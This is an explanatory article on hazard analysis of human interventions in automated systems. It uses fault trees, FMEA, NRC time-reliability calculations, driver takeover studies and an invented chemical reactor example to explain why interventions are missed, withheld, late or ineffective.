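# Hazard analysis of failed human intervention in automated systems

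## What is a hazard analysis, and where can a human response fail in it?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which people look for the causes of an accident before it happens, so that they can eliminate or control them. The main techniques came from missile programmes, nuclear power and the chemical industry, and engineers now apply them to aircraft, cars, medical devices and most other machines that can kill people. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, points out that an analyst needs a model of the system's design and a model of how accidents happen before starting. Either model may exist only in the analyst's head.

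Many automated systems run themselves almost all the time and rely on a person to intervene when the automation goes wrong. An intervention is an action by which a person stops, corrects or takes over an automated process while it runs. It can fail because nobody was watching, because the person saw the problem but acted too late, or because they held back when stopping the system would cost too much. The study of such cases could be called "intervention-centred hazard analysis", but no standard method has that name. Engineers do parts of this work under other headings. One is human reliability analysis, a set of methods for describing human failures in a risk model and estimating their probability. Others are fault trees, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), interface design, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of looking for unsafe control actions even where no part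 has failed.

People are poorly placed to intervene in automated systems. *Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems* (Hussey and Atchison, 2000) summarises the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument from the 1980s that automation leaves operators with the tasks the designer could not automate, gives them less information about the system, and erodes the skills they would need in an emergency. Bainbridge also held that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than half an hour to a source where little happens. She concluded that the system must detect abnormalities itself and use alarms to alert the operator. Alarms help the operator notice a problem, but they do not help the operator respond to it.

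### An illustrative reactor

In an invented example, a chemical reactor makes its product in batches under automatic control. A controller feeds a reactive ingredient into the vessel, and a cooling circuit carries away the heat of the reaction. At minute 0 the cooling fails, but the controller keeps feeding the ingredient. An alarm sounds in the control room at minute 2. At minute 10 the batch passes the point of no return, after which no human intervention can prevent the harm. By then the reaction produces heat so fast that the vessel will burst a little later.

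The operator can only go to a local panel beside the reactor and quench the batch, flooding it with cold liquid until the reaction stops. Quenching destroys the batch. The plant has no temporary intervention, meaning a limited and reversible action, such as pausing the feed, after which the automation could resume. The operator has eight minutes between the alarm and the point of no return, and must either destroy the batch or risk losing the vessel.

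A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident if nothing interrupts it. Here the hazard is an uncooled vessel that is still taking in reactive feed, and the accident is the burst. A safeguard is anything, technical or human, that people rely on to stop a fault from becoming an accident. A real reactor would normally have several, such as a relief valve and an automatic shutdown. The example reactor has only the alarm and the operator, which is poor design but makes the example simpler.

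### Fault trees and FMEA

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of events that can cause it. Bell Laboratories devised the technique in 1961 for the US Air Force, which wanted to know what combinations of failed parts could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981 to codify what people had mostly passed on by teaching. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the NRC handbook the leading technical source on the subject.

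The analyst puts the accident at the top, works out what could directly cause it, does the same for each cause in turn, and joins the answers with gates. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if every event below it happens. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reproduces a small tree from the original Bell study, for a hot-water tank. The tank ruptures if its relief valve fails to lift (A) and the burner also fails to shut off. The burner stays on if the temperature device fails to actuate the controller (B), or the controller fails to actuate the gas valve (C), or the gas valve fails to close (D). In symbols:

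rupture = A AND (B OR C OR D)

A cut set is any combination of these basic events that is enough to cause the accident, and a minimal cut set is one from which the analyst can remove nothing. The tank has three: {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. The combination {A, C, D} would also burst the tank, but it is not minimal, because either C or D could go. Event A is in every minimal cut set, which is a good reason to spend money on the relief valve first. If the events are independent of one another, the probabilities follow directly:

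P(rupture) = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C)) × (1 − P(D))]

For small probabilities, this is close to P(A) × [P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]. Thomas warns that the independence assumption may not hold even for hardware, because heat or vibration can wear several parts at once.

FMEA works in the opposite direction, using a table to trace each way a part or function can fail forward to its consequences. It dates back to a US military procedure of 1949. MIT OpenCourseWare gives an example row for the main hoist motor of a bridge crane. The failure mode is that the motor does not move, and the causes are defective bearings, worn brushes or broken springs. The local effect is that the hoist cannot rise and its brake holds it still; the effect on the whole system is that the load hangs where it is. Many versions of the table add three ratings, commonly from 1 to 10: how severe the effect is, how often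 the cause occurs, and how likely the existing checks are to miss it. Analysts have traditionally multiplied the three to rank the rows. A motor that stops and leaves the load safely on its brake would get a low severity rating, while a brake that lets go would get a high one. Each row covers a single failure, so the table leaves out the combinations of failures that a fault tree is designed to show.

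### The operator as one event

A conventional fault tree for the illustrative reactor needs only three boxes. The vessel bursts if "cooling lost while feed continues" AND "operator fails to respond". These two events form the only minimal cut set. The FMEA may have no row for the operator. Instead, it has a row for the coolant pump, which records that if the pump stops, the batch overheats and the vessel bursts. In the column for existing controls, the analyst writes "alarm; operator quenches batch", and the risk looks tolerable.

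Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, trace this habit to the field's beginnings in the US nuclear programme of the 1960s, when analysts treated the operator as one more component with some probability of failing. These analysts recorded a failure to respond as an error of omission and an unintended action as an error of commission.

Treating a human failure as a single event seems right for calculating probabilities, but it is much less useful for finding out what to change in the plant. The NRC's 2022 human reliability method, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, still places human failures in the risk model as basic events. It advises analysts to start with the whole action as one task and to split it only where the conditions that affect performance differ between parts. According to the guidance,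 splitting the action too finely hides the context in which people work and leaves the analyst with a tedious number of probabilities to estimate.

"Operator fails to respond" is too broad because it covers an operator who was asleep, one who took the alarm for a faulty sensor, one who was unwilling to lose the batch, and one who was halfway to the panel when time ran out. Up to minute 10, the plant's records would look identical in all four cases, showing an alarm at minute 2 and no quench.

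Ready-made lists of operator errors only partly help in a hazard analysis. Hussey and Atchison reproduce a typical one, with entries such as action omitted, action too early or too late, right action on the wrong object, and information not obtained. Most of these entries describe what an observer could see, so "action omitted" covers both an operator who never noticed the problem and one who noticed it and chose not to act. Hussey and Atchison report that techniques based on such lists give good analyses of slips and misapplied rules but have difficulty with decisions. They also largely set aside deliberate breaches of safe practice because, they say, defence personnel have the training and discipline to avoid them. Even if that is true, it doesn't cover an operator who breaks no rule but decides to wait after weighing a certain loss against an uncertain one.

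Some analysts have broken human failure down into its causes. In 1983 MITRE, a US research organisation, drew a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system. One branch covers an air traffic controller who gives no instruction to two aircraft in conflict. An OR gate joins three possible causes: the controller does not perceive the conflict, perceives it but cannot devise a manoeuvre to resolve it, or might be able to devise one but does not have the time. An AND gate joins the two conditions for the first cause, which are that the controller does not see the conflict in the flight information and that the automatic alert does not bring it to mind. The alert can fail in this way because it does not appear or because the controller believes it is a false alarm.

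This fault tree is much better than one box, because it separates not seeing from not having time and includes disbelief. But Thomas points out that it omits one of the most ordinary possibilities, that the alert appears on the display and the controller does not look at it. He explains that the fault tree technique gives analysts rules for combining causes but very little help in finding them, so they write down what they already had in mind. Thomas was arguing for STPA, a rival technique, so his criticism should be discounted somewhat. Still, anyone can check that the branch is missing, and its absence suggests that an analyst who wants to split up a human response needs a list of places to look.

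### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

The NRC's method supplies such a list by dividing a human response into macrocognitive functions, the high-level mental tasks that must succeed for the response to succeed. Detection is noticing cues or gathering information. Understanding is combining that information with what the person already knows to make sense of the situation. Decisionmaking covers choosing a strategy, planning and weighing options, including the simple go/no-go choice about an action that a procedure already prescribes. Action execution is carrying out the decision on a physical part of the system.

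In the reactor example, the operator must hear the alarm, recognize that cooling has stopped while the feed continues, decide to sacrifice the batch, reach the local panel, and operate the quench correctly.

A fifth function, interteam coordination, applies when separate teams have to work together. The NRC generally counts the control room crew and the operators out in the plant as separate teams, so this function would apply if the control room crew had to radio a colleague at the panel. In the illustrative plant, one person does everything, so only the other four functions apply.

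This scheme assigns a failure to a function only if the earlier functions went well. A failure of understanding means that people detected the right cues but misread them, and a failure of decisionmaking means that they detected and understood the cues but decided wrongly. This matters for studying interventions because it separates people who knew what was happening and still did not act from those who failed at an earlier step, while a single category, "fails to respond," would group them together.

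It also makes the arithmetic simple. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities of failing at detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action, the probability of failing somewhere is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

The NRC works through a real example labelled "Operators fail to initiate feed and bleed cooling". Feed and bleed is an emergency way to cool a pressurised-water reactor that has lost the normal water supply to its steam generators. The crew pumps water into the reactor's own cooling circuit at high pressure and lets it out through relief valves. The analysts assign detection a failure probability of 3 in 1,000, because the crew has to pick out several competing signals. Understanding gets 1 in 1,000, the lowest value the method allows for it. Decisionmaking gets slightly more, 1.2 in 1,000, to account for emotional stress. Action gets 3 in 1,000, because the procedure includes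 a note to act quickly and the analysts judge that a sense of urgency triples the chance of a slip. Together these come to about 8.2 in 1,000. The NRC separately calculates the chance of running out of time, by comparing the time available with the time required, and then combines the two results.

An older NRC model of the same event gives 20 in 1,000. The difference partly reflects different estimates of the crew's reliability, but the two analyses also cover different things. The older model leaves out diagnosis, on the ground that the need for action is obvious. It puts a number only on the physical execution, which it then multiplies by ten for barely adequate time and by two for stress. A reader who saw only the fault tree would not know about this difference in coverage, because the event's box has the same name in both analyses.

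The newer analysis is least convincing on the decision to start feed and bleed. The analysts treat this decision as straightforward, given the procedure and the control room indications, and their figure does not account for what feed and bleed would cost the plant. Under the method's guidance, analysts are supposed to ask what competing goals bear on a decision, but the worked example includes none. A figure that did include the cost would not be easy to test either. Much of the data on rare human failures comes from simulators, and Thomas quotes the objection that operators in a training simulator never face the billion-dollar trade-offs of a real severe accident.

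### Four ways for an intervention to fail

The functions describe what goes on in the person. An analyst studying an accident also needs to know what happened to the intervention, and can find out by asking four questions in order. Did the person notice the problem? Did the person decide to act, and stick to that decision? Did the action take effect before the point of no return? Did it bring the system to a safe state? The analyst names the failure after the first question answered "no". These names are working categories that do not come from the NRC, but they have the same conditional structure as its failure modes.

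| Failure | Definition | In the illustrative reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed intervention | The person does not notice the problem | The alarm sounds among a dozen others and the operator never picks it out |
| Withheld intervention | The person notices and could act, but decides not to, or begins and gives up | The operator knows that the cooling has gone, hopes that it will come back, and keeps the batch |
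| Late intervention | The person decides to act, but the action takes effect after the point of no return | The operator goes to the panel and the quench takes effect at minute 11 |
| Ineffective intervention | The action comes in time but does not bring the system to a safe state | The operator starts the quench at minute 7 and stops it too soon, and the reaction picks up again |

The four types of failure do not correspond one to one with the four functions. Failures of detection mostly produce missed interventions, and failures of decision-making mostly produce withheld ones, but slowness at any stage can make an intervention late. Misunderstanding has the most varied effects. An operator who misreads the alarm may see no problem, lose five minutes on the wrong diagnosis, or promptly do the wrong thing. It is therefore worth recording both the type of failure and the stage at which it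 arose.

The division is useful because the remedies differ. A more distinctive alarm might prevent a missed intervention, but it would not help an operator who had already heard the alarm. Moving the quench control into the control room would help with lateness, but it would make a withheld intervention only slightly less likely, since quenching would still ruin the batch. Addressing a withheld intervention requires making the intervention less expensive or changing who bears the loss. An ineffective intervention needs a different remedy, such as a display that shows whether the quench liquid has reached the vessel.

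### Hard cases

Two analysts ought to sort the same event in the same way, and near the boundaries that takes some care.

Suppose the operator hears the alarm at minute 2, takes it for the faulty sensor that went off twice last week, and returns to other work. She has heard the alarm but has not noticed the problem, if noticing means realising that the process may be in trouble. By that definition, the intervention is missed because she failed to understand the alarm. The air traffic tree likewise puts a controller who dismisses the alert under "does not perceive the conflict". But if the operator thinks that the alarm is probably false but might be real, and judges that the odds do not justify ruining a batch, she has withheld the intervention. The distinction depends on how strongly she believes the alarm is false, and nobody can determine that exactly afterwards, so it makes sense to include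 both versions in a design study.

Suppose an operator believes the alarm but wants a second temperature reading before he destroys anything. The reading convinces him at minute 9, and the quench takes effect at minute 11. This is a late intervention, because he decided to act but the action came after the point of no return. If the second reading stays ambiguous and he is still waiting when the vessel bursts, the intervention is withheld, because he could have gone to the panel at any moment and kept choosing not to. It is a little uncomfortable that the same habit of mind falls into two categories depending on when the reading became clear. Recording the stage at which the response failed mostly solves this problem, since in both cases the time was spent deciding. A shorter walk to the panel might just have saved lives in the first case, but it would have made no difference in the second.

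An operator who is still trying to work out what the alarm means when the vessel bursts fits none of the definitions, because she had not decided whether to act. Her response is best classed as late, because she ran out of time. The same applies to an operator who first notices the trouble at minute 11 and rushes to the panel before the burst. If he notices only when the vessel bursts, the intervention is missed.

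An intervention that the operator reverses is harder to classify. Suppose an operator opens the quench valve at minute 6 and closes it twenty seconds later. If he closed it because he saw the batch going to waste, lost his nerve and hoped for the best, he gave up, and the intervention is withheld. If he closed it to limit the mess because the temperature had dipped and he thought the job was done, he did not give up, and the intervention is ineffective. The valve leaves the same trace in the log in both cases, so only the operator's own account could distinguish them afterwards. But a designer can tell in advance whether the panel would let someone mistake a dip for a recovery.

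Suppose the operator holds back, the cooling happens to return by itself at minute 6, and the plant loses neither the vessel nor the batch. An analyst should still record this as a withheld intervention, because the operator could not have known the cooling would return, and next time it may stay off. This does not mean she behaved badly. Adhikari and colleagues argue that "error" is a social judgement, that one person may call an action a failure when another finds it reasonable, and that a well-judged decision can still turn out badly. So the four names are best read as descriptions of what happened to the intervention.

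Last, an operator may quench the neighbouring reactor instead of the overheating one. The NRC discusses a similar case, in which someone switches off the wrong one of two neighbouring pumps, and analyses it as two separate failures: the intended pump stayed on, and the other went off. In the reactor case, the intervention is ineffective for the overheating reactor. Quenching the neighbouring reactor needs its own event in the analysis only if it changes the course of the accident, for instance by reducing a shared supply of quench liquid. The four categories exclude actions that create a hazard where none existed, such as turning off a working automatic safeguard in the mistaken belief that it has malfunctioned. The NRC's guidance has analysts search for those separately, as errors of commission.

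## How is the time a person needs compared with the time the system leaves?

An intervention is late when the time required exceeds the time available. The time available runs from the first usable sign of trouble to the point of no return. The time required is how long the person takes to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act, plus how long the system takes to respond. Both times vary between occasions, so analysts try to estimate the probability that the intervention will be late.

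### The intervention timeline

The analyst first lists the moments in order. The list for a typical response in the illustrative reactor might look like this, with all times invented.

| Moment | Minute | What fills the time before it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault: cooling fails while the feed continues | 0 | |
| First usable sign: the alarm sounds | 2 | The temperature climbs to the alarm setting |
| The operator notices | 2.5 | Her attention is on other work |
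| She has a diagnosis | 4 | She compares the alarm with the flow and temperature readings |
| She decides to quench | 5 | She weighs the loss of the batch |
| She starts the quench | 7 | She walks to the local panel and operates it |
| The quench takes effect | 8 | Cold liquid fills the vessel and the reaction slows |
| Point of no return | 10 | Two minutes to spare |

She has eight minutes and needs six. The NRC uses much the same timeline with different terms. Its "system time window" runs from the start of the event until the action would no longer help, which is ten minutes here. Subtracting the two-minute delay before the alarm gives the time available. The NRC divides the time required into cognition time, which covers detection, understanding and decision-making, and execution time, which includes travelling to the site, collecting tools and putting on protective equipment.

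Analysts can easily stop counting the time needed too soon. The NRC tells them to count until the plant reaches the condition that defines success, even if the person finished work long before. In its example, a crew must cool a system and bring its pressure below a set value. Starting the cooldown is quick, but reaching the required temperature typically takes much longer. In the reactor, an operator who starts the quench at minute 9.5 has used the right control before the point of no return, but her intervention is still late because the quench does not take effect in time.

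The NRC's delay lasts until the system has produced the cue and the operators have acknowledged it, but the time required also includes detection. An analyst who applied both definitions literally could count the same half-minute of noticing twice. Measuring both times from when the alarm sounds avoids this, and the reactor figures are measured that way. They also depend on the alarm being usable. If it sounded exactly like the alarm for a harmless fault, the first usable sign might be a temperature reading some minutes later, and the operator would have less than eight minutes.

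The time available depends mostly on engineering. To estimate it, the NRC suggests simulating heat and fluid flow several times under different conditions, doing simpler calculations (such as how long a tank takes to drain at a given flow), or asking experts. When an accident calls for several actions in a row, the time available also depends on the crew, because a delay in one action leaves less time for the next.

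### Why comparing two averages misleads

A typical operator on a typical day would intervene in time, needing six minutes and having eight. But the NRC reports that while most crews finish close to the median time, a small number often need far longer, for many reasons besides differences in training. Late interventions come largely from those slow responses, which an average does not show. Similarly, an average time available does not show the batch that is hotter than usual and reaches the point of no return at minute 8.

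Nuclear analysts have typically used a single figure for the time required, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. In *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that single figures have served the industry well, but say they can mask the risk from differences between crews, plant conditions and environments. The NRC's software accepts a single value for time available but has no option to enter one for time required. Aviation regulators have also relied on single assumed response times, including for the Boeing 737 MAX.

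### The calculation

In the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, the probability of being late is the probability that time required exceeds time available, with each treated as a distribution:

P(late) = P(T_req > T_avail) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] × f(t) dt

Here F(t) is the probability that a person needs no more than t minutes, and f(t) is the probability density of having exactly t minutes available. For every possible t, the analyst multiplies the probability that the person needs longer than t by how likely that t is, then adds up the results. If the time available is a fixed number a, the integral reduces to 1 − F(a). The NRC has used this simpler form for workers who have 60 seconds to escape from a confined space.

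For the time required, the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. A lognormal time can never be negative, and it has a long tail of slow responses. The recommendation rests on work by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which tried four distributions on recorded completion times and found that the lognormal fitted best. An analyst can describe it with a median m and a log standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. With a fixed time available,

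P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(a/m) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve.

In the illustrative reactor, the time available is 8 minutes, the median time required is 6 minutes and σ is 0.4. The logarithm of 8/6 is 0.288, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.72. The chance of being late is therefore about 0.24, although the typical operator has two minutes to spare. The slowest 5% of responses take more than 11.6 minutes.

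Installing a quench button in the control room removes the two-minute trip to the panel and cuts the median to 4 minutes. The natural logarithm of 8/4 is 0.693, and dividing it by 0.4 gives 1.73, so the chance of being late falls to about 0.04.

The NRC adds lateness to the other ways of failing by the formula

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

P_t is the probability of acting too late, and P_c is the probability of failing through a mistake when there is enough time. The NRC assumes a normal working pace when calculating P_t and includes in P_c the extra mistakes people make under time pressure. If the reactor operator were as reliable as the feed-and-bleed crew, with a P_c of 8.2 in 1,000, the total would still round to 0.24. Training that eliminated all these mistakes would barely lower this plant's probability of failure, while the button would prevent most of the failures.

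### How far to trust the answer

These results depend on assumptions that an analyst could reasonably change. Some alternatives for the reactor:

| Assumption | Late with local panel | Late with control-room button |
|---|---|---|
| As above: σ = 0.4, exactly 8 minutes available | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Less spread between responses: σ = 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time available also varies: median 8 minutes, σ = 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
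| The button saves every operator exactly two minutes | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The NRC offers the value 0.28 to analysts who have only a point estimate. It implies that the 95th-percentile response takes 1.585 times as long as the median. PNNL derived it from actions inside nuclear control rooms, and the NRC cautions that it may give over-optimistic results for actions elsewhere. The reactor operator has to leave the control room, which is a reason to prefer something like 0.4. With the button she could stay there, so an analyst might argue for 0.28 and claim a risk of 0.007. Changing this one uncertain parameter improves the result sixfold, so the claim would need measurements to support it.

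Letting the time available vary makes little difference for the reactor with its local panel, but it can matter a great deal when the calculated risk is small. In an example from the NRC, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30. If the time available is fixed at 30 minutes, the chance of being late is 0.00013. If it follows a lognormal distribution, the chance is 0.0029, and if it follows a Weibull distribution, 0.025. The highest result is about 190 times the lowest, although the medians are the same. A calculated one-in-four chance of being late is therefore fairly robust, but a chance of one in several thousand may mostly reflect the analyst's choice of distribution.

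The last row of the table lowers the median and keeps σ fixed, which assumes that every response shrinks in proportion, so an operator who would have taken 12 minutes now takes 8. That might be right if slow operators are held up on the way to the panel. If they are slow because they cannot work out what the alarm means, the button saves them only two minutes. They are then late whenever they would have needed more than ten minutes at the old panel, which happens about one time in ten. An alarm that sounded two minutes earlier would give the same 0.10. To choose between 0.04 and 0.10, the analyst needs to know which stage delays the slow operators, and cannot learn that from total response times.

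### Where response times come from

Simulators supply most of the measured times in the nuclear industry. According to the NRC, PNNL's work on time required draws on records of control-room actions from the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States and from research organisations in Norway, South Korea and the Czech Republic. A simulator can present the same rare fault to many crews, but the crews know that they are in a simulator and that something is about to go wrong.

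The automated driving experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) shows how strong that expectation can be. Participants first learned what the car could and could not do. They then worked on a memory task while the car drove, and 30 to 60 seconds later the car signaled them to take over. They had been told to drop the task immediately and begin resuming control. This design is sensible for comparing conditions within an experiment, but the times it produces are likely to be far too low as estimates of how long a person takes after months without a fault.

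In a walk-through, staff carry out or talk through the steps on site while an analyst records how long each one takes. This works well for timing travel and the operation of doors and valves, but badly for timing diagnosis, because whoever does the walk-through usually knows which fault is under study. It may also miss conditions that can lengthen a response. The NRC's list of these includes a blocked route, a security system that denies access, a missing key, fatigue and a second emergency that needs the same staff.

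When analysts have no measurements, they ask experts. The NRC suggests asking how long the five fastest and the five slowest of 100 crews would take, and by when half would have finished. The answers give points on the distribution of times. In one of the NRC's examples, half the crews start up a portable generator within 30 minutes and 95% do so within 40, which implies a σ of about 0.17. If 45 minutes were available, about 1% of crews would be late. But experts may remember ordinary crews better than slow ones. If half the crews still finished within 30 minutes but only 80% finished within 40, σ would be 0.34 and about 12% would be late.

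Structured interviews are supposed to reduce such errors. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop on estimating time required and time available, with four experts from the NRC and two from industry. It lasted two and a half hours and covered methods and pitfalls, so it did not test whether experts' estimates are accurate. The NRC's guidance recommends independent observers to watch for bias, but the project lacked the resources for them.

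Incident records are useful because the danger was real and unannounced, but they usually show when a control moved, not when the person noticed the trouble. An operator who never reached for the control has no response time, so a distribution fitted to completed responses describes only those who acted. The analysis needs separate probabilities for missed interventions, withheld interventions, and cases where time runs out while the person is still waiting, perhaps because acting has drawbacks.

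### Drivers who take over from an automated car

Researchers have measured interventions by drivers more often than almost any other kind. Most of the experiments concern conditionally automated driving, in which the car drives itself and the driver may do something else but must take over when the car can't handle a situation. The car issues a takeover request, and the time budget is the time from that request until the system reaches its limit. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) is a typical study. Each of its 40 drivers had to avoid an obstacle in a simulator four times, in light and heavy traffic and with time budgets of 3 and 5 seconds.

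*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers of vehicle control. It cites a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, probably the one that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 from 129 studies. Mean takeover times in those cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. It found no consensus on a takeover time that would hold in all situations.

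Means like these do not show how slow the slowest drivers were. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over without an emergency, with a long tail of slow responses. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so the 25.7 seconds should not be read as a failure. But a designer who had planned around the meta-analysis's 2.72 seconds would have greatly underestimated the time that driver took. Liang and colleagues likewise find that takeover times are typically skewed towards slow responses, and warn that a time budget based on the mean may leave slower drivers without enough time to avoid a collision.

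Drivers are usually slower to take over when they are doing a secondary task. *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process* compares drivers who had no other task with drivers doing one of four activities, including watching videos, reading news and answering questionnaires. Drivers without a task put their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds on average, compared with averages of between 1.9 and 2.6 seconds for drivers with one. Liang and colleagues find the same general pattern across studies, especially for mentally demanding tasks. One study in their review found that older drivers were slower, while another found no significant difference by age.

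The laboratory task may not resemble what people do in a car. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* points out that earlier research often gave each driver a single task, whereas people on the road switch between several, and that switching can slow their response. Liang and colleagues also report that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, although most of what researchers know comes from simulators.

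Some of the variation comes from differences between people. *Highly automated driving*, a study of drivers' mental abilities, found that working memory was the main factor in whether drivers avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A figure such as the reactor's 0.24 could therefore mean that every operator is late about a quarter of the time, or that most are nearly always in time and a few are nearly always late. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, but the plant's best remedy might differ, since extra training for a few people could help in the second.

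The driving experiments also cast doubt on the integral above, which treats time required and time available as independent. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with longer time budgets generally take longer to take over. They also perform better, but a very early request brings little further benefit, and drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. An analyst therefore cannot safely apply response times measured with a 5-second budget to a 30-second one. Similarly, an earlier alarm in the reactor might not reduce the chance of being late to 0.10, because an operator who knows she has ten minutes may spend some of the extra time on a second temperature reading.

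Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and set the time budget to that prediction plus a buffer. They consider this approach promising but say it needs further study. Its success would depend largely on whether the car could recognise a slow driver in advance.

### A first reaction is not regained control

Studies differ in which event they use to mark the end of takeover time. ISO 21959, an international standard, defines takeover time as the time from the request to the start of manual driving. According to Liang and colleagues, some researchers define that start as the first visible sign of readiness, such as hands on the wheel. Others use the first deliberate input, commonly identified by a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. Neither event shows that the car is safe again. Liang and colleagues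 chose deliberate input, partly because the time to get physically ready varies little between situations and may be close to a reflex.

After first reacting, a person can need more time to restore safety than the reaction itself took. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, the request to take over came once the car had drifted 1.5 metres off course. Drivers without a secondary task had their hands on the wheel after 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to bring the car back to a safe position. Drivers with a task took at least half a second longer on average, and those reading news took almost 5 seconds. The car's greatest deviation was about 2.8 metres with or without a task, and the difference was mainly in how long the car stayed in a dangerous position afterwards.

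Recordings from real roads show a similar delay. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Drivers using this assistance often take over without any request. Wang and Zhou studied 6,206 of the takeovers in detail, excluding those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to intervene before the system switched off. A log that records only the switch-off would put the start of those interventions too late.

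Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, the time until a car would hit the one ahead if both kept their current speeds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision was lowest in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This is partly a result of selecting cases where the gap was already closing, since such a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The driver still needs that time, and measuring only the first reaction leaves it out.

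The recordings have limits as a source of response times. Many came from drivers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their own cars, and these drivers may not be typical. Wang and Zhou also define an event by the assistance switching off, so the data exclude drivers who should have taken over but never did.

For the reactor, silencing the alarm might be the equivalent of putting hands on the wheel, and starting the quench at minute 7 would be the equivalent of the first deliberate input. An analyst who measured only to the start of the quench would use a median of 5 minutes instead of 6 and calculate a 0.12 chance of being late, half the chance found by measuring until the quench takes effect.

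## Why do operators hold back from an intervention they could make?

The lateness calculation assumes that an operator who understands the alarm decides to quench within a minute or so. Some operators would take much longer, and some would never decide to act. In the illustrative reactor, quenching is certain to destroy a batch, but the reactor might not burst without it. The operator therefore has a reason to hesitate, and hesitating leaves less time for the quench to work.

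### What an intervention costs

A person or organisation can lose something by intervening, and different people bear different parts of that loss, as the reactor example shows (its details are invented).

| Cost | In the illustrative reactor | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost production | The batch, and the hours in which the vessel makes nothing | The plant |
| Restart work | Emptying and cleaning the vessel, then starting again | The plant and the crew |
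| Damage done by the stop itself | Cold liquid strains a hot vessel | The plant |
| Danger to the person acting | The quench panel is beside a reactor that may burst | The operator |
| Blame for a false alarm | A ruined batch that nobody needed to ruin | The operator |

An intervention can itself cause serious damage. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a nuclear plant whose steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, have boiled dry. Pumping water into a hot, dry steam generator may rupture its tubes and release radioactivity. Operators may be reluctant to do it even when it is the better long-term strategy.

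Unlike the other drawbacks of intervening, blame usually follows only if the alarm was false. But a successful quench removes some of the evidence that it was needed, since the vessel is still standing. An operator may therefore expect to have to justify even a correct decision.

A lack of authority is more an obstacle to intervening than a reason against it. If the reactor operator needs a supervisor's permission to quench, the time required must include finding the supervisor, explaining the problem and getting an answer. If the supervisor refuses, the analyst should record that the supervisor, not the operator, withheld the intervention. Some decisions are made above the supervisor's level. Xing and colleagues note that venting a reactor's containment building would involve people outside the control room crew.

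### When acting is worth the cost

A comparison of expected losses shows when an intervention is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the fault is real and will cause the accident unless somebody acts. Let C be the loss caused by intervening, s the chance that the intervention works, and L the loss it would prevent. An operator who acts always incurs C and still suffers the accident if the fault is real and the intervention fails, while one who does nothing suffers the accident whenever the fault is real.

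expected loss from acting = C + p(1 − s)L

expected loss from doing nothing = pL

Acting has the lower expected loss when psL is greater than C, which gives the rule:

act if p > C / (sL)

For the illustrative reactor, suppose that a quench costs the plant 200,000 dollars and a burst costs it 10 million. The chance of a quench being late is 0.24, and operators make a few other mistakes, so s is about 0.75. The threshold is 200,000 divided by 0.75 times 10 million, which is about 0.027. Quenching is therefore worthwhile for the plant whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 1 in 37.

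If one alarm in ten is real, p is 0.1 and the plant gains by quenching at every alarm. Ten quenches cost 2 million dollars, including nine for false alarms, but they prevent an average of 0.75 bursts, which saves 7.5 million dollars.

The operator may weigh a stop against an accident differently from the plant. She will have to explain nine ruined batches to her manager, while the company and its insurers bear most of the cost of a burst. Suppose she counts a stop as 1 and an accident as 5, while the plant counts them as 1 and 50. Her threshold for stopping is then a probability of 1 / (0.75 × 5), or about 0.27, that the alarm is real. Since only one alarm in ten is real, she waits, even though she understands the alarm as well as anyone could.
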